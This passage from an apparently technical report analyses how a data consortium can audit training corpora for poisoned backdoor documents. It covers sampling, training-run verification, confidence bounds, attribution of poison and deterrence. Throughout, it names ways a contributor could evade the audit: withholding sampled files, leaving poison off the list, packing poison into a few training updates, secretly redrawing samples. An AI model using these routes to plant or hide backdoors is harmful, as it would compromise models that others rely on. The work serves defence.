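A contributor that can't influence the draw may still refuse to hand over a document, so NoCherry counts any sampled document the contributor doesn't produce as a failure. A sample with a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned document contains only about three on average. If missing documents didn't count as failures, the contributor with 20 million documents could defeat the audit by reporting about three of its 238,000 sampled files as corrupted, which would look like an ordinary technical fault.

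NIST notes that a procedure may have to choose a new item when a selected one is unavailable. Unless the missing document also counts as a failure, a contributor can withhold a poisoned document and have it replaced with one that is almost certainly harmless.

Financial auditors follow a similar rule. Under *AS 2315*, a standard from the US regulator of company auditors (PCAOB), auditors testing whether a company follows its own controls should ordinarily count a selected item as a violation if they can't examine it. When they check account balances, they should also consider whether a missing document casts doubt on the integrity of management or employees.

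The rule can be hard on honest contributors. If one file in 100,000 is unreadable, a sample of 238,000 has a 91% chance of including at least one. A contributor should therefore test every file before signing the list and keep backups. A copy from any source is acceptable if it has the right hash. The problem rarely arises if the joint team already holds the full text when the contributor signs the list.

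Election audits can tolerate mistakes in the ballot manifest, the list of how many ballots each box holds. Because of such a mistake, a random number might point to the 142nd ballot in a box that holds only 140. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) shows that if officials treat every ballot they can't find as the worst possible one for the reported winner, the audit is at least as strict as it would have been with a correct manifest. This works even when the manifest omits some ballots, as long as officials know an upper limit on the true total and draw numbers up to that limit.

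An election audit can tolerate a few worst-case ballots because the winner usually leads by many votes, but an audit that looks for a single poisoned document can't tolerate any worst-case documents, so its list must match the training text exactly. If the consortium trained on 250 documents missing from the list, and the auditor drew numbers up to the true total, a 1.19% sample would have a 95% chance of including the number of at least one missing document.

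### What should the list contain?

NoCherry's guarantee covers only the documents on the list, so a contributor could leave the poisoned ones off. The PCAOB describes the same limit in accounting, where an auditor who samples a company's recorded debts can't find unrecorded ones, but might find them by sampling later payments. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) points out that election officials who draw from the electronic records miss paper ballots that have no record, and those who draw from the paper miss records that have no ballot.

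A computer can check every training document against the list. It hashes each document on its way into training, applies the contributor's salt, and looks for the result on the list. This takes only hours because nobody has to read the documents. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* advises against deriving a ballot manifest from the same equipment that produces the records under audit. By the same logic, the software that assembles the corpus shouldn't be the only source of the list, and a second member should compute the hashes independently from the stored files.

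The consortium must also decide whether to list the raw deliveries or the text that remains after filtering. If it lists the raw deliveries, each contributor can sign the list of its own documents and is then clearly responsible for any poisoned document on it.

The sample size an audit needs depends on the proportion of documents that are poisoned. Filtering before the audit leaves fewer documents, but it reduces the number that must be sampled only if poisoned documents survive the filter at a higher rate than ordinary ones.

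The evidence is mixed. In tests by Graf and colleagues, pages with planted comments survived slightly less often than pages with ordinary ones, which would increase the required sample by about 30%. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that a quality filter kept 42.6% of the text from one source of web poison but only 11.2% of ordinary crawled pages, which would reduce the required sample by almost three-quarters. An auditor can't know in advance which case applies.

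The better reason to audit after filtering is that the model learns from the filtered text. To keep contributors accountable, the joint team should record each document's original hash and which delivery it came from. Deleting documents doesn't change the hashes of those that remain, but cleaning or rewriting a document changes its hash, so in that case the team has to record both hashes.

### Changes after the draw

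Deleting documents after the draw does not weaken the audit. If 250 poisoned documents are left after the deletion, there were at least 250 on the list when the auditor drew the sample, so the audit had at least its planned chance of drawing one. The guarantee does not cover text that someone adds or alters after the draw, so that text needs its own list and draw.

Whoever runs the training could also ignore the list. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system for checking what a training run actually used. The system keeps a signed record of every update, the small adjustment a model makes after each batch of text, with hashes of the batch and fingerprints of the model before and after. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check whether the recorded text produces the recorded change. In tests on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system lengthened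 training by at most 19%. It caught nearly all substitutions on the scale of known poisoning attacks when the substitutions were spread evenly over the run.

The system would be much less likely to catch poison concentrated in a few updates than poison spread across many. If someone slips 250 unlisted documents into 250 different updates, the system has a 92% chance of repeating at least one of those updates. If all 250 are in the same update, the chance is 1%. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, about four consecutive batches of poison were enough to plant a backdoor. The system would have only a 4% chance of repeating at least one of four such updates, and raising this to 95% would mean repeating more than half of the run.

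The fast version also depends on a disguised program running on the trainer's computers, and Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't imitate or alter it. This is a strong assumption if the trainer is a state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers repeating parts of a training run in a data centre that all the parties trust, which would avoid relying on the trainer's machines.

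### Agreed data can still be harmful

Similar checks exist for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, from March 2026, the customer supplies the data and hashes it. The company records hashes of the model's intermediate states during training. Afterwards the customer picks some blocks of the computation at random, and secure hardware recalculates them. As in NoCherry, the company has to submit its hashes before it can know which blocks will be checked.

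The customer draws the blocks with its own private random numbers, which is enough when nobody else has to be convinced that the draw was fair. In a consortium, the auditor has to convince every member, which requires public randomness.

In this kind of check, poisoning means that the company replaces some of the customer's data with its own. In one scenario, the company swaps in 1,401 poisoned examples, which affect at least 22 blocks, and checking a tenth of the relevant blocks gives a 90% chance of detecting the swap. If those examples had been in the customer's data from the start, every check would have passed, because the company would have trained on exactly the data it had agreed to use.

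## What do a hit and a clean result prove?

Suppose the auditor has read a fair sample drawn from a complete list. If the auditor recognised no poisoned documents, the members will want to know how much poison could still be in the corpus. If the auditor did recognise one, they will want to know how much poison there is, who put it there and what to do with the delivery it came from.

### How much poison can a clean sample miss?

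Assume a perfect reader for now. If a share p of the corpus is poisoned, each document drawn is harmless with probability 1 − p, and all n are harmless with probability of about (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. To find the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with one, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

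p ≈ 3/n

If n random documents contain no poison, the poisoned share of the corpus is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule is the earlier sample-size shortcut, n ≈ 3N/D, solved for D.

Reading one million documents without finding a poisoned one therefore puts the poisoned share below three in a million. In the reference case, that limit is 3,000 documents, 12 times the 250 the auditor is worried about.

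| Clean reads | Upper limit on D, 95% confidence | Upper limit on D, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 million | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 11.9 million | 250 | 380 |
| 100 million | 28 | 44 |

In the last row, the limit is slightly lower than the rule gives because the auditor has read a tenth of the corpus, leaving less of it unread. *Missing data as data* gives the example that hearing of no burglaries from 99% of a population is much better evidence than hearing of none from 10%.

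The limit is not an estimate of how many documents are poisoned. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can suggest a higher frequency than the true one. A small trial gives a high limit because it is small. Likewise, a million clean reads give no reason to think that the data contains 3,000 poisoned documents, or any at all.

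The rule also works for parts of a corpus. A uniform sample of a million includes about 20,000 documents from a contributor who delivered 20 million. If all 20,000 are harmless, the rule puts the poisoned share of that delivery below 0.015%, or 3,000 documents, which is the same limit as for the whole corpus. So the audit can't rule out that this one contributor planted nearly all the poisoned documents. If the reader has a 50% chance of missing each poisoned document, independently of the others, every limit doubles.

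### Confidence is not the chance that the corpus is clean

The 95% in "95% confidence" describes how often the sampling method gives a correct upper limit on poisoned documents. A member may misread it as a 95% chance that the corpus is clean, but even the largest samples in the table leave that limit above zero.

The 95% describes the sampling method. If a corpus contained 3,000 poisoned documents, about 95% of random samples of a million would include at least one. The common mistake is to read the 95% as the probability that the limit from one particular sample is correct. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces this mistake to a confusion between what is known before the data arrive and what is known afterwards. The method has a known chance of giving a correct limit before the sample is drawn, but once a limit has been calculated, it is either correct or not,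 and the method alone gives no probability for that. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that such a probability requires a prior, which is a further assumption about how likely the possibilities were to begin with.

Experts make this mistake too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. Experience made no meaningful difference. Another research group has criticised that test's methods, but the review found similar difficulties in several countries and with other questions.

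An auditor's wording can help keep readers from mistaking a clean result for proof that the data contains no poison. In Australian studies that Lytsy and colleagues describe, 39% of students took a statistically non-significant result to mean "no effect" when it was presented as a significance test, but only 13% did when it was presented as a confidence interval. An auditor should therefore report "no hits in a million reads, so up to about 3,000 poisoned documents remain possible" rather than "passed".

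### What a clean result does to a suspicion

Members want to know the probability that a corpus is poisoned despite a clean result. If 100 of 1,000 consortia had 250 poisoned documents in their corpus, and each of the 1,000 ran an audit with a 95% detection probability, all 900 harmless corpora would give clean results, and so would five of the poisoned ones. Five of the 905 clean results, or 0.55%, would be wrong.

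Now suppose 900 of the 1,000 corpora are poisoned. The same audit gives clean results for the 100 harmless corpora and 45 of the poisoned ones, so 31% of the clean results are wrong.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let q be a member's prior suspicion, the probability it gives to an attack with 250 documents before the audit, and let P be the audit's detection probability. After a clean result:

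remaining suspicion = q(1 − P) / (q(1 − P) + 1 − q)

The table applies it to three audits. The first covers a million documents and the second 11.9 million, both with a perfect reader. The third also covers 11.9 million, but its reader recognises only half of the possible designs, so its detection probability is 47.5%.

| Suspicion before the audit | After a clean audit with 22% power | With 95% power | With 95% selection, half of designs recognisable |
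|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.78% | 0.05% | 0.53% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 0.55% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 44% | 4.8% | 34% |
| 90% | 88% | 31% | 83% |

A million clean reads barely lower the suspicion of a 250-document attack, but they lower it much more for larger attacks. They reduce the member's 10% suspicion to 0.9% if the attack uses 2,500 documents, and to practically zero if it uses 500,000, provided the reader can recognise the design. If the developers train on the poisoned documents four times, so that an attack needs only 63 of them, the 0.55% in the table doesn't apply, and 11.9 million clean reads lower the 10% only to 5.0%.

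Animal health authorities state this assumption openly. In a review of methods, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain that a claim that a population is free from infection always refers to a "design prevalence", the lowest level of infection that the survey sets out to detect. A consortium that publishes a probability should likewise publish the poison count it assumed.

### A clean record that was wrong

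In *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) applied Bayes' theorem month by month to polio tests of paralysed children and wastewater in Nigeria. From 2014 to 2016, each month's tests had only a 5% to 9% chance of detecting the virus if it was still circulating. The 23 clean months from August 2014 raised the probability that the country was free of the virus from a prior of 50% to 85%.

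In July 2016 doctors found new cases in the north-eastern state of Borno, and genetic evidence suggested that the virus had been spreading there undetected. This doesn't refute the calculation, since an 85% probability of elimination should be wrong about one time in seven. By August 2020, after four more years without a case, the model put the probability at 98%, and officials certified that Nigeria had eliminated the virus.

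The prior strongly influenced the result, which matters for a data audit too. Nightingale and colleagues suggest asking experts for one that fits the local situation. The virus had survived where conflict kept health workers out, although reporting rates for paralysis were well above target in most districts. Many clean results from places that inspectors can reach are weak evidence about a place they can't. In a data audit, clean results are likewise weak evidence about poisoned documents whose design a reader can't recognise.

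### Members who start from different suspicions

Members of a consortium won't agree on the prior probability of an attack. A close ally of the suspected contributor might start at 1% and a rival at 50%. Both can accept the same audit, because a clean result multiplies everyone's odds of an attack by the same factor, 1 − P, where P is the audit's power. With 95% power, that factor is one-twentieth. The rival's probability then falls to 4.8%, which is still almost a hundred times the ally's 0.05%.

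Election audits offer a way to avoid settling on one prior. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* describes running several audits in parallel on the same sample, including, for each candidate, one that starts out biased towards that candidate. Counting stops only when every audit has met its stopping condition, so even a loser's supporters can see that the ballots outweighed a prior in their candidate's favour.

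A consortium could keep sampling until every member's suspicion is below 1%. With a perfect reader and no hits, a member who starts at 10% needs 9.5 million reads from the reference corpus, one who starts at 50% needs 18.2 million, and one who starts at 90% needs 26.8 million. The most suspicious of the three therefore needs less than three times as many reads as the least suspicious. Disagreement about the reader is much harder to resolve. A member who starts at 10% and thinks the reader can recognise only half of designs will still be at 5.3% after the reader has gone through the entire corpus and found nothing.

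### How much poison does one hit show?

The formula assumes that nobody mistakes a harmless document for poison. Meletis and colleagues note that animal surveys usually make this assumption because inspectors investigate every positive test until they confirm it or rule it out. An auditor has to do the same and make very few mistakes. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a machine screening 11.9 million documents flags about 12,000 harmless ones. If the people checking them wrongly confirm only one in 10,000, there is still a 70% chance of at least one false hit.

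A confirmed hit shows that poison is present but gives only a rough idea of how much. One hit in a million reads suggests about 1,000 poisoned documents in the reference corpus, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25 to 5,600. One hit in 11.9 million reads suggests 84, with an interval from about two to 470.

A hit doesn't show that there are enough poisoned documents for an attack to work. An audit of 11.9 million reads has an 11% chance of producing a hit even if the corpus contains only ten poisoned documents. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* gives a similar warning to users of a tool for planning disease surveys. They can conclude that prevalence is below the chosen threshold if every test is negative, but one positive test doesn't show that it is above the threshold.

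### Poison from strangers

A hit also doesn't show who wrote the document. A contributor who collects text from the web may deliver poison that strangers put there.

Poison Fountain, an online service launched around the start of 2026, deliberately produces such text. Website owners can redirect AI companies' crawlers to it, and it answers each request with newly generated text or code that reads normally but contains errors. Futurism, citing a source of the technology site The Register, reported that Poison Fountain's members work for major US AI companies.

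*Anti-AI in the Wild* examined 2,000 of its responses. Three annotators checked 322 of them and found false facts, broken logic or misused programming functions in 68%. The study then ran the responses through four published sets of training-data filters.

| Filters | Poison Fountain output kept | Unfiltered text or code kept |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (code) | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| C4 (text) | 50.8% | 15.3% |
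| FineWeb (text) | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| DCLM-baseline (text) | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Most of the unfiltered web pages were not in English, and the filters remove such pages, so the comparison for text is less alarming than it looks. Of the pages that passed the language check, C4 kept 46.8% and FineWeb 33.2%. Most Poison Fountain text resembles technical documentation, and the filters treated genuine documentation much the same way, with C4 keeping 55.3% of it and FineWeb 0.3%. The filters check a document's format but not whether it is true.

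Common Crawl added 14 documents from Poison Fountain to its public archive in six crawls from January to June 2026. It also added 550 from two "tarpits", websites that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. One tarpit page had entered FineWeb's published dataset. The study trained no models, so it doesn't show that any of this text does harm. A reader looking for planted text would be right to flag Poison Fountain's errors, even though they aren't a backdoor.

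### Can the consortium tell who did it?

The signed list of hashes shows whose delivery contained the document, but not whether that contributor wrote it, collected it unknowingly, or was the victim of a break-in.

If the six crawls were each about as large as June's, which had 2.1 billion pages, the 564 stored documents made up roughly one in 22 million pages. A contributor who delivered 600 million web pages would then unknowingly include about 27 such documents. An audit that reads 1.19% of the delivery would have a 27% chance of drawing at least one of them, or 0.8% if only Poison Fountain's output counts as poison. These are rough estimates, and both chances could easily be too low, since the study counted only sites that people had disclosed on Reddit.

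Suppose the other members think there is a 10% chance that this contributor planted 250 documents. By Bayes' theorem, a hit alone raises that chance to 93% if strangers' poison is as rare as Poison Fountain's output, but only to 28% if it is as common as all three sources together. The members therefore need to look at what the document is. A hit in a court archive that no outsider could edit is much stronger evidence against the contributor, or someone with access to the contributor's systems, than a hit in a web crawl.

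For web text, the auditor can look up the same address in an independent archive such as Common Crawl. If the archive has an identical copy, the contributor didn't alter the page after collecting it, though the contributor might have put the page online. A different copy doesn't prove that the contributor altered the page, because Poison Fountain returns new text for every request, so two honest crawlers would never receive the same page from it.

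### What should happen after a hit?

Deleting the document and moving on would achieve almost nothing, because most of the poison would still be in the corpus.

The auditor should start by searching every delivery for similar documents, since several members may have used the same source. This search is better suited to documents that teach a model one trigger, because they have something in common, than to Poison Fountain's errors. Every error the annotators confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses, and the phrases that recurred were ordinary text. For poison like that, the auditor should instead check everything from the same website or batch of files.

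The next step is to read much more of the delivery. If 50 poisoned documents remain among 20 million, the auditor needs to sample 1.2 million for a 95% chance of drawing at least one. But at the prices given earlier, Claude Haiku 5.5 could read all 20 million for about $2,900. This reading should also be more reliable than the first, because the reader has already detected one document of this design and the auditor can now describe what to look for.

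People should still make the final judgement. When *Anti-AI in the Wild* asked six language models to find the errors in Poison Fountain's output, the best model agreed with the human verdict on 80% of documents, though none of the six was among the strongest available.

Reading every document before rejecting a delivery also protects an innocent contributor. Under the rules in *Bayesian Tabulation Audits*, officials must examine every ballot before they overturn a reported result, so a misleading sample can delay a correct result but never reverse it. The protection is weaker for a contributor, because reading every document doesn't show who planted the poisoned ones.

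The consortium can avoid part of this problem by deciding whether to use the text separately from whether to penalise the member. It can exclude a delivery because the text is unsafe, whoever is to blame, but it needs evidence of who poisoned it to penalise the member.

Rejecting a delivery can remove much of the corpus, since the largest one in the five-contributor example makes up 60% of it. Meletis and colleagues describe weighing each possible error by its consequences. If a delivery has a 28% chance of containing a working attack, rejecting it makes sense when training on the attack would be at least 2.6 times as bad as losing a harmless delivery (0.72/0.28).

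### Should any hits be acceptable?

The strictest rule is to reject a delivery after any hit. Similarly, under some animal health rules, a country loses its disease-free status after a single confirmed case. *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea*, a study of Danish dairy herds, also calculated the probability of a weaker claim, that fewer than 0.2% of herds were infected. That claim can still be true if inspectors find a few cases.

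A consortium could similarly tolerate one or two hits. The table shows how often each rule would reject a delivery if the auditor reads 1.19% of it and recognises all the poison in that sample.

| Rule | 250 documents planted by the contributor | 50 documents from strangers | 10 documents from strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject after one hit | 95% | 45% | 11% |
| Reject after two hits | 80% | 12% | 0.6% |
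| Reject after three hits | 57% | 2% | 0.02% |

Rejecting a delivery after any hit can penalize honest contributors of web text. Allowing one hit makes wrongful rejection much rarer but raises the share of attacks missed from a twentieth to a fifth. The auditor can restore the 95% detection rate by reading 1.9% of the delivery instead of 1.19%. An honest contributor whose delivery contains 50 poisoned documents from strangers would then face a 25% chance of rejection, and one with ten would face a 1.5% chance.

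The number of hits is a poor guide to a contributor's guilt, because three hits from a known public source are less worrying than a single document that pairs an odd phrase with a harmful instruction. It would be better for the consortium to investigate after any hit and decide whether to reject the delivery after the full reading. If outsiders planted the poison, the consortium could remove it and keep the rest. It should accept that explanation only if independent records show where the text came from, since the text's appearance alone doesn't establish its origin.

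## Can a low chance of detection still deter?

An audit of a million documents has a 22% chance of drawing any of the 250 poisoned ones in the reference corpus, so finding none would not show that the corpus is clean. The audit might still discourage an attack, because a state with a lot to lose may not want to take a one-in-five risk of exposure.

### How large must the penalty be?

The economist Gary Becker's 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment* treats a potential offender as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the chance and size of the punishment. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* applies this idea to audits. Suppose a contributor gains G if its poison goes undetected and loses R if the auditor detects it. With a detection probability of P, cheating is worth (1 − P)G − PR on average, while honesty is worth zero. A contributor that cares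 only about averages has no reason to cheat if:

P ≥ G / (G + R)

Solving for the penalty gives R/G ≥ (1 − P)/P. The penalty must be at least about 3.5 times the gain when the detection probability is 22%, 19 times when it is 5%, and 99 times when it is 1%.

This assumes that the consortium penalises every contributor whose poison it finds. If it penalises only half of them, the penalty has to be twice as large. The table gives the required penalty as a multiple of the attacker's gain. We assume there that the consortium always removes the poison it finds, so the attacker gains nothing from it.

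| Detection probability | Every hit penalised | Half of hits penalised | One hit in ten penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 198 | 990 |
| 5% | 19 | 38 | 190 |
| 22% | 3.5 | 7 | 35 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

An attack with a 95% chance of detection will probably fail, which makes it unattractive even if the consortium rarely punishes anyone. If the chance is only 22%, the attack will probably succeed, so deterrence depends almost entirely on the penalty.

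### Would a state expect to pay it?

Finding poisoned documents doesn't show who planted them, so a state has a good chance of avoiding the penalty by blaming strangers or a break-in. The right-hand columns of the table are therefore more realistic than the first, at least for text collected from the web.

The other members also have to be willing to punish poisoning when they detect it. Nuclear safeguards have the same weakness. When the IAEA finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports this to its members and the United Nations, and governments decide what to do. In a consortium, expelling the contributor that supplied 60% of the text would hurt everyone else, and the culprit's allies might oppose it. The members could agree beforehand on a penalty, such as a deposit that a guilty contributor forfeits. But they would still have to agree on who was guilty, and with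 a 22% chance of detection, the deposit would have to be several times what the attack is worth.

Nobody knows what a hidden backdoor is worth to a state. If it worked in software that a rival's ministries or armed forces relied on, it could be worth more than any penalty the partners could impose, particularly if the state expected a war. In that case, the formula gives no useful threshold.

However, the most valuable backdoors may also be the easiest to find. In the published experiments, getting an agent to reliably run harmful commands took hundreds of thousands of poisoned documents, and a million reads would almost certainly include some of them. Even if a valuable attack needed only 2,500 documents, the audit would have a 92% chance of selecting at least one, and a penalty of about a tenth of the gain would deter the attack. A low detection probability is a serious problem only if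 a state can get a valuable backdoor from a few hundred documents, or can write documents that the reader doesn't recognise as poisoned.

Deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimate of the detection probability, which may differ from the auditor's. Suppose a state tests its documents on commercial AI models and concludes that the auditor's reader has only a one-in-ten chance of recognising them. It will put the risk at 2.2% instead of 22%, and the penalty would have to be 44 times the gain to deter it. Publishing the sample size doesn't help if the state thinks the reader will miss everything it has written.

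*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check compliance with rules on AI training. It assumes a "covert adversary", who breaks the rules only if they can still appear to be complying. Deterrence works best against a state like this, and much less well against one that would accept exposure or that expects its partners to do nothing after an audit finds a poisoned document.

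### Is certainty more important than severity?

In the formula, a 1% chance of detection with a penalty of 99 times the gain deters as well as a 50% chance with a penalty equal to the gain. Evidence from ordinary crime suggests that the 50% chance would work better. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist whose work Karamuk and colleagues cite, reviewed this evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He found much more consistent support for the deterrent effect of likely capture than of severe punishment, and concluded that the chance of capture matters more.

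How criminals respond to punishment is weak evidence of how states would. People often commit crimes on impulse and may not know what sentence they would face, whereas a government planning a backdoor has time and staff to study the penalty. A severe penalty might therefore deter a government more than it deters a criminal. It might also deter a government less, if the officials who order the attack expect to have left office by the time anyone finds it. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" in its *Safeguards Glossary*, but expects deterrence to increase as the agency gets better at detecting violations.

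Harsher penalties can even increase wrongdoing. Spengler (2014) modelled an inspector facing a corrupt official and a client who might work together. Higher penalties for the client made corruption more likely in the model's equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. A consortium has a different structure, but the result is a reason not to assume that a larger penalty always helps.

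### Why some cheating can persist

Becker's calculation treats the detection probability as fixed. In practice, the inspector chooses how much to inspect and may do less when cheating seems rare. Game theorists study this as an inspection game. Avenhaus and colleagues trace the field to arms-control problems of the 1960s, and their survey also covers accounting and environmental monitoring.

Avenhaus uses public transport tickets as an example. Suppose a ticket costs €3, a passenger caught without one pays €60 instead, and each check costs the operator €1.50. If the operator checks fewer than 5% of passengers, dodging the fare is cheaper on average than paying. If it checks more than 5%, nobody dodges, and the operator pays for checks that find nothing. It then has a reason to cut back, which makes dodging worthwhile again.

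In equilibrium, the operator checks 5% of passengers (3/60), and 2.5% of all passengers travel without a ticket (1.50/60). A dodger either saves €3 or loses an extra €57, which is 19 times as much and matches the formula for a 5% chance of being checked. Some cheating persists because the operator would have no reason to keep checking if everyone bought a ticket.

Avenhaus applies the same reasoning to a state that has signed an arms-control treaty. If inspections never produce false alarms and their cost doesn't matter, the state complies whenever the detection probability is above G/(G + R). But if false alarms are possible and harm both sides, full compliance is no longer an equilibrium, because an inspector who expects full compliance would rather not inspect. Suppose an inspection detects a violation 22% of the time and falsely accuses an honest state 5% of the time. If the inspector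 gains ten times as much by catching a violation instead of missing it as it loses from a false alarm, the state cheats about one time in 45, even when the penalty is large enough that it would comply if it were certain to be inspected.

In Avenhaus's model, the inspector can avoid this result and bring the state back to full compliance by committing to always inspect and credibly announcing how many false alarms it will accept. A consortium could make a similar commitment by writing the size of the audit into its founding agreement and setting aside the money in advance. Otherwise, after several years of clean results, members may well decide the audit is a waste of money.

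### What nuclear inspectors aim for

Nuclear inspectors often accept detection probabilities well below 95%. *Detection probabilities in fuel cycle oriented safeguards* treats the amount of material to protect and the time allowed for detection as settled, but says detection probabilities leave "a certain degree of freedom in interpretation". The IAEA's glossary lists three common levels for planning a sample: 20% (low), 50% (medium) and 90% (high).

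The IAEA now tailors its targets to each state, considering how that state could obtain material for a bomb. The glossary's example for fresh reactor fuel is a 50% chance of detecting items missing all or most of their material. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) report in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* that the IAEA requires a high probability of detection for used fuel about to go into dry storage casks, because inspectors will find it difficult to check the fuel again.

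The type of material also determines how quickly inspectors must act. The table lists the significant quantities that inspectors try to protect and the IAEA's estimates of how long it takes to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
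| The same materials in pure, unirradiated compounds | The same | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

If a state diverts low-enriched uranium, inspectors may have several more chances to notice before it can build a weapon, so a low chance of detection at a single inspection matters less. A consortium doesn't have the same warning time with a backdoor, because the attacker may be able to use it as soon as the model is in service.

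Inspection time is another reason to accept a detection chance below 95%. For a pond holding 2,500 used fuel assemblies, Krieger and colleagues calculate that an experienced inspector would need about 17 hours of measurement for a 50% chance of detection and 53 hours for 90%. They consider the longer time unrealistic.

Sampling is also only one of the IAEA's checks. Inspectors use seals and cameras, compare records, analyse dust for traces of undeclared work and sometimes arrive unannounced. They can do less checking at certain facilities if the IAEA has concluded that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. A consortium that copied the 20% level without comparable checks would have much weaker protection.

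An IAEA booklet adds that deterrence matters in "very few cases, if any", because states sign safeguards agreements voluntarily and intend to keep them. Most members of a data consortium probably also intend to be honest. For them, the audit is useful mainly because it reassures their partners, but a 22% chance of detection gives little reassurance that no small attack took place.

### Five deliveries

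Repeated audits can turn a low detection probability into a high one. Suppose a contributor delivers a new corpus of a billion documents every year for five years and plants 250 poisoned documents in each. If the auditor reads a million documents from every delivery, the chance of missing the poison is 78% each time. The chance of missing it all five times is 0.78^5, or about 29%, so the auditor has about a 71% chance of exposing the contributor at least once. Bevill and colleagues combine the detection probabilities for different groups of nuclear material in the same way.

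The 71% chance of detection over five deliveries is a strong deterrent only if the attacker needs all five to succeed, in which case a penalty of 0.4 times the total gain is enough. The attacker might need all five if the consortium retrains its model from scratch every year and the backdoor is useful only if it is always there. If the attacker wants only one working backdoor, it can poison a single delivery and face a 22% chance of detection, so the penalty still has to be 3.5 times the gain. The same is true if each successful delivery brings a separate gain, because the attacker can decide separately whether to poison each one.

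If the contributor can secretly redraw a sample five times, the chance of detection falls to 0.22^5, or about 0.05%, and the penalty has to be roughly 1,900 times the gain to deter poisoning.

Shavit describes a case in which a rule-breaker would have to face more than one inspection. Under the proposal, AI chips would occasionally save fingerprints of the model they are training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for signs of a forbidden training run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, each as powerful as an Nvidia H100, and secretly trains a model the size of GPT-3. Finishing in 30 days would take about 120 chips. To have a 90% chance of catching at least one of them, inspectors would have to examine about 2,000 chips a month.

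The company could use only 12 chips and train for 300 days. Each monthly inspection would then have just a 21% chance of finding one of the chips, but the ten inspections together would again have a 90% chance. Shavit calculates that stretching out a run in this way raises the chance of escaping detection by less than 5%. Spreading 250 poisoned documents over five deliveries is similarly unhelpful to an attacker, because an auditor who reads a million documents from each delivery still has a 22% chance of selecting at least one poisoned document.

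A contributor has finished its part once it hands over the text, whereas the company has to keep its chips running. A consortium can keep the contributor at risk of detection by storing the text and drawing a new random sample from it every year. Five samples of a million documents each, drawn from the same corpus, have a 71% chance of including at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, even if the contributor attacked only once. Later audits could also use better AI readers, which might recognise a poison design that the first reader missed. But the attacker may already have used the backdoor by then, so late discovery deters an attacker only if the penalty still applies years after delivery.
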